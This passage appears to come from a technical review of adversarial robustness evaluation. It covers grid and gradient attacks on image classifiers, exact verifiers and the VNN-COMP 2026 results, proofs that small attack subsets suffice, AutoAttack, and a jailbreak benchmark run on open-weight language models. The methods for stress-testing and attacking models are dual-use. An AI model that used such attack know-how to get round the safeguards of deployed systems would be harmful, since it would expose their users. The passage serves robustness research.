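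The strongest earlier defence in the typo study has the same problem. It is a neural network that predicts the intended words before passing the text to BERT. Each variant of a sentence may produce different predictions, and no short list covers them all, so an exact test would have to run every variant. Jones and colleagues could only use the beam search, which lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 35.3%. They expected the true figure to be far lower, so their own system's lead is at least the 36 points they report. The gap for the typo-corrector could be as large as 35.3 points, many times the gaps measured on the encoded models.

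### Rotated and shifted images

An attacker who may only rotate and shift a picture chooses only three numbers: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size. They tested every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 per image.

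They compared this grid with two attacks that need less computation. One ran 200 steps of gradient search on the three numbers from a random starting point. The other tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The table shows percent accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

| Classifier | Unchanged images | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
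|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, trained on pixel attacks | 98.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

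Gradient search did worse than ten random tries on every classifier. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it found a third of the breakable images, while the random tries found about four fifths. On the MNIST classifier trained on pixel attacks, an evaluator using only gradient search would have reported 81% robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 1.2%.

On the last ImageNet classifier, accuracy was slightly higher under gradient search than with no attack. This is possible because the search starts from a random rotation and shift and does not have to return to the original image. Training on transformed images made this classifier more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.6%) than on unchanged ones.

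To find out why gradient search failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for several images. The plots showed many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. A gradient search stops at the nearest peak or gets no direction on flat ground, whereas ten random tries test ten different places. With pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starting points reached similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the low peaks are harder to escape when there are only three numbers to adjust. An attack set can therefore be very hard to search with a gradient method even when it is small enough to search by brute force.

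Ten random tries are not a reliable substitute for the grid either. They left the standard MNIST classifier with 73% accuracy, while the grid left it with 26%. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, repeated the comparison in a small project with a different MNIST network and got 27% for the ten tries and 0% for the grid. A more elaborate search, which samples around the best transformation found so far, left 38% accuracy after 100 tries, making it a weaker attack than ten independent random tries.

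The grid is only a subset of the full attack set, because angles and shifts vary continuously. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring grid points are 2 degrees or 1.5 pixels apart, and a failure could lie between them. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, checked for such failures with a finer grid of 75 angles and ten shifts in each direction, or 7,500 transformations per image. They ran both grids on three kinds of trained model for each of three image datasets. Accuracy was 0.38 to 2.45 points lower on the finer grid, and the largest drop was from 68.14% to 65.69% on CIFAR-10.

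These drops are small compared with the gaps for gradient search. Yang and colleagues found that one CIFAR-100 classifier kept 65.0% accuracy under gradient search but 33.4% under the coarser grid. The finer-grid results therefore support treating the 775-point grid as a close approximation to the worst case. However, all the models in the check were trained on difficult rotations and shifts, and none classified ImageNet pictures, so the ImageNet figures in the table have no comparable support.

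Grids become impractical as the attacker gets more options. Barbany Mayor also allowed the attacker to slant the image and to stretch it separately in each direction, so six numbers describe each transformation instead of three. With 31 values for each of the two angles and five for each of the other four numbers, a grid would need about 600,000 transformations per image, so Barbany Mayor used random tries instead. The most robust model was 76% accurate against ten tries and 40% accurate against 100. Its true worst-case accuracy is lower still, by an unknown amount.

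### Solving small networks exactly

An attacker who can change every pixel has far too many options to check on a grid, but a solver can sometimes find the worst case by using the network's structure. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and finding the worst input is a routine calculation. But a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$, so a solver has to rule out enormous numbers of them at once.

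*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini et al., 2017) used a solver called Reluplex to measure how close a standard attack comes to the best possible one. The solver determines whether any image within a given distance of the original fools the network. If it finds one, the researcher reduces the distance and runs the solver again. Once the solver establishes that no such image exists, the last fooling image is provably the closest, up to the precision of the search.

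The study used ten MNIST digits, two measures of distance and two networks, one of which had been trained on attacked images. For each digit, the attack targeted each of the nine wrong labels, which gives 90 searches per combination of network and distance measure, and 360 in all. Each search began with an image from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, and Reluplex then looked for a closer one. The difference between the two images' distances from the original digit is the attack's error, measured in distance instead of accuracy.

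Reluplex timed out on some of these searches, even though the networks were small. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* therefore gives separate averages for the completed searches and for all 90. Only the completed searches give an exact answer, and they may be the easier cases. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes the method as the first serious calculation of exact robustness, but as too slow for large networks.

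The review credits Tjeng and colleagues with a more efficient version. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose that the allowed changes to the image can move a neuron's input $z$ anywhere between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ positive. Its output $h$ then obeys

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le u\,a,\quad h \le z - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

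The constraints force $h = z$ when $a = 1$ (the neuron is on) and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$ (the neuron is off). The solver searches for the allowed image that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the correct class's score. If the correct class still scores highest on that image, the network is safe around this input; otherwise the solver has found a failure. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no 0-1 variable, so tight bounds $l$ and $u$ make the problem much smaller.

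Most current tools use branch and bound. They replace the exact on-off rule with looser linear limits, which give a ceiling on how badly the network can do. If the ceiling is low enough, the network is safe. If not, they split the problem in two, for example into the case where one neuron is on and the case where it is off, and compute a tighter ceiling for each half. They discard the halves they can prove safe and keep splitting the rest until they find a proof or a failure, or run out of time. Branch and bound can also serve as an attack, because it concentrates on the regions where a failure is still possible and, unlike a gradient search, doesn't stop at the first local maximum.

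### Attacks and proofs in the 2026 competition

An annual competition measures progress in these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on 3,373 cases in the main track. Each case consists of a network, a property the network should have and a time limit. A tool scores by proving that the network has the property or by producing an input that violates it. The organisers check each such input by running the network on it.

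The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of another 1,182, leaving 209 cases, or 6%, without a correct answer. It gave a wrong answer on one of these and neither proved nor disproved the other 208. Five image-classifier benchmarks account for 190 of the 209.

One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It looks for violations only by projected gradient descent and then attempts a quick proof, so we can use its results to compare gradient search with the best known answers. The table compares the violations the two tools found on seven of the benchmarks.

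| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 38 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 126 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 | 1 |

The true number of violations is known for the first two rows. Gradient search found every violation in the sentence classifiers, where the attacker moves a 30-number summary of a sentence within a small box. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of 47 violations, although these networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs.

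SoundnessBench is an extreme case because its designers planted violations that gradient search would have trouble finding. It proves that a network can have many failures and still pass a gradient attack, but it does not show how often this happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. Across the 16 main-track benchmarks on which SuperSimple has results, it found 1,007 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. SoundnessBench accounts for 45 of the 80 additional violations, a set of logic puzzles written as networks for 16, and a power-grid benchmark for six. The designers of the power-grid benchmark had adjusted it until a simple gradient attack failed. The remaining 13 come from ACAS Xu, TinyImageNet and CORA. A better-tuned gradient search might have found some of them without branch and bound.

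The four ordinary image benchmarks in the table contain 640 cases. Gradient search found 205 violations and α,β-CROWN found 209, but α,β-CROWN left 113 cases undecided. Gradient search therefore found between 64% of the violations, if every undecided case has one, and 98%, if none do. The higher figure may also overstate how well gradient search performs, since the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark kept some cases because they knew of adversarial examples, which an attack had presumably found.

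A benchmark of small vision transformers gives better evidence about failed attacks. It contains 200 images, selected after removing every image that a gradient attack could break in 1,000 restarts and those that were easy to prove safe. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 safe, and no tool found a violation in any of the other 77, which remain unresolved. The attack's failure therefore correctly indicated safety for at least 123 images.

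Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues count them as correct, but under the competition's rules a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. The designers had already removed nearly all the images with known violations, so this benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

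The organisers and designers often choose cases for their difficulty, so the share of undecided cases in the competition does not carry over to ordinary test sets. Ladner and colleagues also report results for six image classifiers on 10,000 test images each. The classifiers' developer had trained them to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. Those images alone took almost 35 days of computing.

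The fewer images are left undecided, the more precisely a classifier's robust accuracy is known. One CIFAR-10 classifier, tested with colour changes of up to 2 steps, was provably robust on 60.3% of images and undecided on 14.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. For another, tested with the common limit of 8 steps, the range is only 35.5% to 36.8%. If an attack left this second classifier with 45% accuracy, the evaluator could prove a gap of at least eight points between that figure and the true worst case.

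### From small models to large ones

The models whose true worst case can be computed are unusual, partly because their designers gave up accuracy to make them easier to check. The agglomerative encodings lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by ten points. The classifier with the narrow range at 8 steps gets only 57% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images right, whereas the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained gets 74% right even under AutoAttack. Training a network so that its safety is easy to prove may also make its failures easier for an attack to find. A small gap on such a network is therefore weak evidence that the gap is small on a more accurate one.

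Whether an exact answer can be computed depends on more than the size of the network. The competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. However, some of these cases let the attacker change only one pixel. None of the 18 contained a violation, so they cannot be used to measure how many failures an attack would miss.

The type of neuron can affect the gap more than the size of the network. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only +1 or −1. These classifiers have fewer than two million parameters, far fewer than VGG-16. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 cases, while SuperSimple solved none, probably because such neurons, like 0-1 loss, provide no useful gradient for a gradient search. An evaluator who had measured a near-zero gap on ordinary image classifiers and assumed the same here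 would have greatly underestimated the gap.

None of these studies measures the gap for a chatbot. Exact methods need a precise attack set and a formula for failure, and usually neither is available for a chatbot. The closest comparison is the typo study, which also involves text and a large attack set, but its exact answer depended on an encoder that no ordinary language model has.

Models whose true worst case is known are still useful for testing attacks. The Carlini study encouraged other researchers to try new attacks on the images whose closest adversarial examples it had found. If an attack misses many known failures on a small network, an evaluator should fix it before relying on it elsewhere. If it finds them all, the evaluator has only learned that it works on networks of that kind.

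## Mathematical conditions under which a subset is enough

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a small set of tests gives the worst-case loss exactly or to within a known error. The five conditions below make this possible, though their guarantees differ greatly in strength. Whether each condition holds depends on both the attack set and the model, so a subset that is enough for one model can miss nearly every failure of another, and a subset may no longer be enough if the threat model changes.

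### Corner points

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot x$, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The attacker may change each coordinate of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, so the full attack set is a box around $x$. Changing coordinate $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $w_i\delta_i$, which is never lower than $-\varepsilon|w_i|$. The coordinates don't interact, so the attacker can reach all these minimums at once by moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The lowest score in the box is therefore

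$$\min_{x'\in S(x)} w\cdot x' = w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. One corner of the box gives the exact worst case.

With $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and $x=(1,0.5,1)$, the score is 2.0 and $\|w\|_1$ is 3.5. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the score at the worst corner, $(0.5,1,0.5)$, is 0.25, so the classifier is still right. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, the lowest score is −0.1, so the classifier fails.

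*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives this formula for two classes. With ten classes, the evaluator needs nine corners, one for each wrong class. The formula also depends on the shape of the attack set. If the attacker can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.6, the corner that caused the failure is out of reach. The lowest score is then $2-0.6\times 2.29$, or about 0.63, so the same classifier is safe against these attacks.

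Corners are also enough when the loss is convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph, it never rises above the straight line joining them. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the corners, so a convex loss there is at most the same weighted average of the losses at the corners, which cannot exceed the highest of them. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this proof to build networks known to be robust.

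Any of the $2^n$ corners of an $n$-dimensional box may have the highest loss. For example, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the loss $(x_1-x_2)^2$ is 4 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two. Its gradient is zero at the centre, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. Finding the corner with the highest loss for a sum of many such terms is the MAXCUT problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

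Troxell and colleagues keep the number of corners manageable by letting only some coordinates affect the output. With 20 such coordinates there are about a million corners, which a computer can test quickly. These networks are harder for general-purpose verification tools. Of the five tools they tried, the best three each solved 19 of the 22 cases within ten minutes per case.

Testing only the corners of the box can miss the worst attack if the score for the right answer is convex, because the attacker wants to lower that score and its lowest point may be inside the box. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute the score $|x-0.5|-0.2$, which is 0.3 at the original input $x=0$. If the attacker may choose any $x$ from −1 to 1, the scores at the two ends are 1.3 and 0.3, so the network passes both tests. At $x=0.5$ the score is −0.2 and the network fails. An attack that takes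 one full-sized gradient step lands on $x=1$ and misses this failure.

A convex score permits a different shortcut. It never falls below its tangent at any point, so one test and one gradient give a guarantee:

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla g(x)\|_1.$$

In the example, this proves the network safe for changes of up to 0.3, the exact size at which failures begin. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to classifiers trained to have a convex score. The guarantee covers only positive cases. It can prove that an attacker cannot make a positive case look negative, but making a negative case look positive requires raising the score, and the tangent puts no upper limit on the score.

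A deep network's score usually curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, because each layer adds and subtracts the outputs of many neurons. Its worst input can therefore lie anywhere in the box, but attacks on images tend to finish at corners. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran projected gradient descent to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network and found that it had changed most pixel values by the full 8 steps up or down. This is weak evidence that the true worst case lies at a corner, because each iteration of the attack moves every pixel towards one of its limits. There are also about $10^{925}$ corners, far too many to test.

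### Inputs that the model treats alike

If a model gives the same output for every input in a group, one test per group is enough. The loss depends only on the output and the correct answer, so it is the same throughout the group. The maximum over one representative of each group therefore equals the maximum over the full attack set. For example, a text classifier that converts everything to lower case needs only one test for the 32 ways of capitalising "movie". The encoder in the typo experiments created such groups.

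Troxell and colleagues built an extreme case in which the whole attack set is one group. The first layer of their network applies this function to each coordinate, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU:

$$t + \sigma(\alpha - x) + \sigma(x - \beta).$$

For any $x$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both ReLU terms are zero and the output is $t$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.6, an attacker who must keep $x$ in that range cannot affect the rest of the network, however large it is. An attacker who can raise $x$ to 0.7 can change the output to $t+0.1$, so one test is no longer enough.

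The number of groups can grow as fast as the attack set. Suppose a classifier rounds each pixel of a 784-pixel digit to black or white, and the attacker may change each pixel by a tenth of the full range. Only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can then be rounded either way. An image with three such pixels has eight rounded versions, which are easy to test, but an image with 40 has about a trillion. Colour photographs have many more intermediate values. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture were spread evenly, about 190 would lie within 8 steps of the rounding threshold, giving roughly $10^{57}$ rounded versions. Jones and colleagues mention an earlier study that used similar rounding to compute exact robust accuracy on MNIST, but note that the approach transfers poorly to CIFAR-10.

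Text has the same problem, since a sentence has 16,384 encodings if a typo can give each of 14 words either of two codes. The grouping also fails when the attacker gains new options. The typo encoder handles each word separately, and Jones and colleagues expect that adapting it to attackers who insert whole sentences or rearrange the grammar would be harder.

### Covering the attack set

A model may respond differently to every input and still change too slowly to hide a failure between the tests. Suppose that the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and that every allowed input lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one. Let $x^*$ be the worst allowed input and $t$ the tested input nearest to it. Then

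$$\ell(x^*) \le \ell(t) + K r \le \text{highest tested loss} + K r.$$

If the highest tested loss is 0.61, $K$ is 4 and $r$ is 0.02, the true maximum is between 0.61 and $0.61+4\times0.02=0.69$. Halving the distance between tests would lower the upper bound to 0.65.

$K$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The 0-1 loss doesn't have one, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so evaluators apply the argument to the model's scores instead. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.65 and the only other class 0.35, and each probability changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The gap of 0.30 then shrinks by at most 10 per unit, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.03. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use this to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial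 example. If the grid is fine enough relative to the gap at every grid point, their estimate is too high by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell.

In the two-neuron network, this bound reveals a possible failure that the tests missed. The score changes by at most 1 per unit of input. Tests at −1, 0 and 1 all pass, with a lowest score of 0.3, but some inputs lie 0.5 away from the nearest test. The score could therefore be as low as 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and it reaches that value at $x=0.5$.

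Sometimes one test covers the whole attack set. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) trains 18 small networks whose design guarantees that $K$ is 1 for Euclidean distance. Each input can range from −1.6 to −1.4. With two inputs, no point is more than $0.1\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, so a single test at the centre determines the output everywhere to within about 0.14. With four inputs, the margin is 0.2.

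Raghunathan and colleagues also start from a single test, the original image. They take $K$ to be the largest value of $\|\nabla f\|_1$ anywhere in the box. For a linear classifier, $K$ is $\|w\|_1$, and the ceiling equals the exact worst case at the corner. For a neural network, $K$ is usually too hard to compute, so they derived an upper limit on it for networks with one hidden layer. One MNIST network misclassified 4.2% of unmodified digits, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise this error rate above 35%.

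An evaluator who knows $K$ can also extend an earlier proof when the threat model widens slightly. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of a network whose outputs are known to lie between 1 and 8, where anything from −10 to 10 is safe. The wider threat model allows inputs up to 0.02 outside the old range. If $K$ is 100, the outputs can move by at most 2, to between −1 and 10, so the network is still safe and needs no new tests.

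Covering becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.1 and every input must have a test within 0.02 of it in every coordinate, the evaluator needs five values per coordinate.

| Coordinates the attacker can change | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 784 (one MNIST digit) | about $10^{548}$ |

A grid needs more points with Euclidean distance, because the centre of a cell with side $\tau$ is $\tau\sqrt{n}/2$ from the corners. For 784 coordinates, it would need 140 values per coordinate instead of five.

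Attack sets with few adjustable numbers are therefore the best candidates. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. If the evaluator tries 100 values per pixel, there are 78,400 attacks to test when the attacker changes one pixel of an MNIST digit, and about 3 billion when the attacker changes two.

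Rotations and shifts involve only three numbers, but without a known $K$, even the finer grid that Yang and colleagues used could not rule out failures between its points. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) applies the covering argument to the pixels instead of the network. It bounds how fast each pixel can change as the image rotates or shifts, splits the range of transformations wherever the bounds are too loose, and passes the resulting limits to a verification tool.

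An evaluator can also save tests by using the results on both sides of a gap. In one dimension, the loss between two tested points a distance $d$ apart is at most their average loss plus $Kd/2$. If the losses are 0.61 and 0.53 and the points are 0.04 apart, the ceiling with $K=4$ is 0.65, instead of the simpler formula's 0.69. A search can then place its next test where the ceiling is highest. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) shows that this works efficiently in one dimension but the problem is NP-complete in general.

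The hardest part is often finding $K$. Wu and colleagues note that all the image classifiers they studied have a Lipschitz constant, but that a tight value is difficult to estimate. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound. If each of ten layers can triple a change, the bound is 59,049, and the tests would have to be extremely close together even if the network as a whole is much less sensitive. If each layer shrinks every change to at most 80% of its size, the bound is about 0.11. Troxell and colleagues built 50 cases from shrinking layers like these, and all five verification tools they tested solved every case.

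Estimating $K$ from the tests can make the argument circular. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates $K$ by multiplying the steepest slope between sampled points by a safety factor. The estimate becomes large enough in the limit, but an evaluator has to stop after finitely many tests. If a narrow spike lies between the samples, the evaluator sees neither the failure nor the steep slope leading up to it, so the estimate of $K$ is too low when the evaluator most needs it to be right.

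### Random tries when failures are common

The calculation for repeated prompts also applies to randomly chosen inputs. If a share $p$ of the allowed inputs cause a failure, $k$ independent tries all miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1%, an evaluator needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of finding a failure. For small $p$, the required number is about $3/p$, so a failure share of one in a million takes 3 million tries. The dimension of the attack set does not appear in the formula, and random sampling needs no gradient. This explains why ten random rotations could beat a gradient search. If 15% of the allowed rotations and shifts fool the classifier, ten tries have an 80% chance of finding one that does.

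The failure share is often tiny even when failures are easy to find by methods other than random search. In the linear example at $\varepsilon=0.6$, the failures occupy about one part in 10,000 of the box, all around one corner. Random search would need around 31,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding a failure, but calculating the right corner finds one in a single try.

More dimensions usually make the failures rarer. Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size that fails once its score drops by half the maximum the attacker can achieve. An attacker who moves every coordinate in the right direction needs only half the allowed change. Random changes mostly cancel out, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a large enough drop below $10^{-166}$.

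When random tries find no failures, they limit how common failures can be, but not how bad the worst one is. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested 10 million random inputs and treated the highest output found as only a lower bound on the maximum. If the inputs were drawn uniformly and independently, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10 million allowed inputs give a higher output.

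For these networks, knowing $K$ makes the random tests much more informative. The output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so a peak well above the best sample would be surrounded by a sizeable area where the output was also higher than that sample. With two inputs, if the peak exceeded the best sample by more than about 0.00012, this area would cover more than 3 ten-millionths of the square. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the true maximum is within 0.00012 of the best sample. In high dimensions, even a broad peak covers a negligible share of the attack set, so combining the two conditions no longer helps.

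### Diminishing returns

An attacker who may replace 20 words in a 100-word review, with 15 alternatives for each word, has about $2\times10^{44}$ ways to make 20 changes. A greedy attack makes the single most damaging replacement, keeps it, and looks for the next one, which takes at most 30,000 tests. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) identifies conditions under which a greedy attack cannot do much worse than the best possible one.

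Let $f(S)$ be the highest score that the attacker can give the wrong class by replacing only words in the set $S$. This function is monotone (it never falls as $S$ grows) because the attacker can always leave a word unchanged. The extra condition is that $f$ is submodular, or has diminishing returns, which means that adding a word to a set raises $f$ at least as much as adding it to any set that contains the first.

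Suppose the best set has $m$ words and the greedy attack is currently a distance $d$ below its score. Adding all $m$ words would close the whole distance. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least $d$, so at least one word gains $d/m$ or more. The greedy attack picks a word at least that good, which leaves a shortfall of at most $(1-1/m)d$. After $m$ steps the shortfall is at most

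$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^m \le \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

of what it was at the start. The greedy attack therefore achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible increase.

This also gives an upper bound on the worst case. If a greedy attack raises the wrong class's score from 0.10 to 0.30, the best attack with the same number of words can raise it by at most $0.20/0.63$, to about 0.42. A classifier that changes its answer at 0.50 is provably safe from such attacks. If the greedy attack reaches 0.42, the upper bound is 0.61, and the evaluator cannot tell whether a better attack would succeed. When a word has several alternatives, the proof assumes that the attacker can choose the replacements in $S$ jointly, so an attack that never revisits its earlier choices may fall short of $f(S)$.

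Lei and colleagues prove diminishing returns for two simplified kinds of text classifier. The first is a convolutional network, which scans the text in short windows. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and every replacement must raise the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. It must carry only one number from each word to the next, have positive weights on that number and on the output, and use an activation function that flattens out as its input rises. Without such restrictions, finding the best replacements is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers.

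The classifiers Lei and colleagues tested did not meet these conditions. The recurrent one had 512 hidden units, and the convolutional one randomly switched off some neurons during testing. On the convolutional classifier, an attack that replaced one word at a time succeeded on 28.4% of news articles, while their method, which considers up to five words together, succeeded on 45.4%. On spam, the rates were 24.9% and 45.3%. Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the random switching, which can hide the effect of a single word. An evaluator who ran only the one-word attack would have missed many failures.

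Diminishing returns fail when changes reinforce each other. Moon and colleagues give an example with two pixels, each of which the attacker sets to −1 or +1. The loss is $\log(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$. If both pixels start at −1, raising the second one adds 0.57 to the loss. If the first pixel is already at +1, the same change adds 1.43. The exact worst case is still easy to find, because the loss increases with the linear score $x_1+x_2$ and so is highest when both pixels are at +1. The score itself satisfies diminishing returns, since raising either pixel adds 2 whatever the value of the other. Whether the condition holds for a given model and attack set can therefore depend on which quantity the evaluator maximises.

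Moon and colleagues nevertheless built an attack that adds and removes pixel changes in this way. On 100 random CIFAR-10 images, it reached slightly higher losses than projected gradient descent. Their theory guarantees about a third of the maximum when the objective is close to submodular, minus a penalty for every departure from submodularity. The penalty's multiplier is a count of pairs of pixel values that can exceed 2 million for one CIFAR-10 image, so even slight departures can leave no useful guarantee.

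### Checking that a condition holds

An evaluator who can inspect a model may be able to prove from its structure that the score is linear, that the model maps certain inputs to the same code, or that its layers limit $K$. Such proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Troxell and colleagues calculated the exact distance at which certain small networks first fail, then gave verification tools an attack set that stopped at 99.9% of that distance. Several tools wrongly reported a failure, which the researchers attribute mainly to numerical tolerances. On networks that did fail, they also found a bug, since fixed, that made one popular tool report false proofs of safety.

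Evaluators who can only send prompts to a chatbot and read its answers cannot check its structure. They can estimate how often randomly chosen prompts cause a failure, but the estimate depends on how they generate the prompts, and a low rate does not rule out a rare prompt that causes a failure every time. They therefore have to choose their attacks by experiment.

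## Choosing a representative set of attacks and testing it on unseen models

When no theorem guarantees that a few attacks are enough, an evaluator has to test this by experiment. They run a large pool of attacks on some models, look for a small subset that does nearly as much damage as the whole pool, and check whether the same is true on models that weren't used to choose it. On image classifiers, a few attacks usually give a robust accuracy within one percentage point of what a much larger pool gives. There is less evidence for language models, and it comes largely from variants of one model.

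### What counts as representative

Call the pool $P$ and the subset $A$. The strength lost by using the subset on a model $m$ is

$$\hat{L}_P(m) - \hat{L}_A(m) \ge 0.$$

A subset is representative if this difference is small on models that the evaluator did not use to choose it. The subset's gap then has two parts:

$$L - \hat{L}_A = (L - \hat{L}_P) + (\hat{L}_P - \hat{L}_A).$$

Running the whole pool of attacks on a model shows how far the subset's worst-case loss falls below the pool's. The gap between the pool's worst-case loss and the true worst case stays unknown, so a subset can match its pool perfectly and still miss most of a model's failures.

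Testing on unseen models matters because a pool of 17 attacks contains 2,380 sets of four, and some of them will match the full pool on a few models by luck. Attack A3 added nothing in the example with five inputs, but on another model it might be the only attack that breaks some of those inputs.

Some benchmarks use "representative" to mean that the attacks cover the categories of a taxonomy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) chose jailbreaks this way and tried them on eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for jailbreaks, averaged over 11 attacks. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. A worst-case figure could not fall in this way, because an attacker could make the plain request instead. Covering every category makes the attacks varied,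 but it does not show how close they come to the strength of a larger pool.

### AutoAttack and the larger pools

The best-known subset is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence and leaves no settings for the user to adjust:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with a ratio loss takes the strongest wrong class's score minus the right class's score, and divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant therefore has no effect on this loss, though it can ruin the gradient of cross-entropy.
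- FAB looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within the limit.
- Square uses only the model's outputs, so it does not need a gradient.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares AutoAttack with plain projected gradient descent, run for 100 steps on cross-entropy, on published defences. On the ten top CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, AutoAttack gave robust accuracies 2.2 to 6.9 percentage points lower than gradient descent. On 11 ImageNet classifiers, the difference was 2.0 to 9.2 points.

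Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller difference in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. They write that on ImageNet, plain gradient descent typically comes within 1% of the leaderboard's figure. They recommend runs of 1,000 steps or more, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rest may come from the choice of models.

To measure what AutoAttack misses, Xie and colleagues also ran a combined pool of 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 classifiers. Robust accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under the pool by 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine of them and by 0.99 points on the other, a defence listed as "Mixing".

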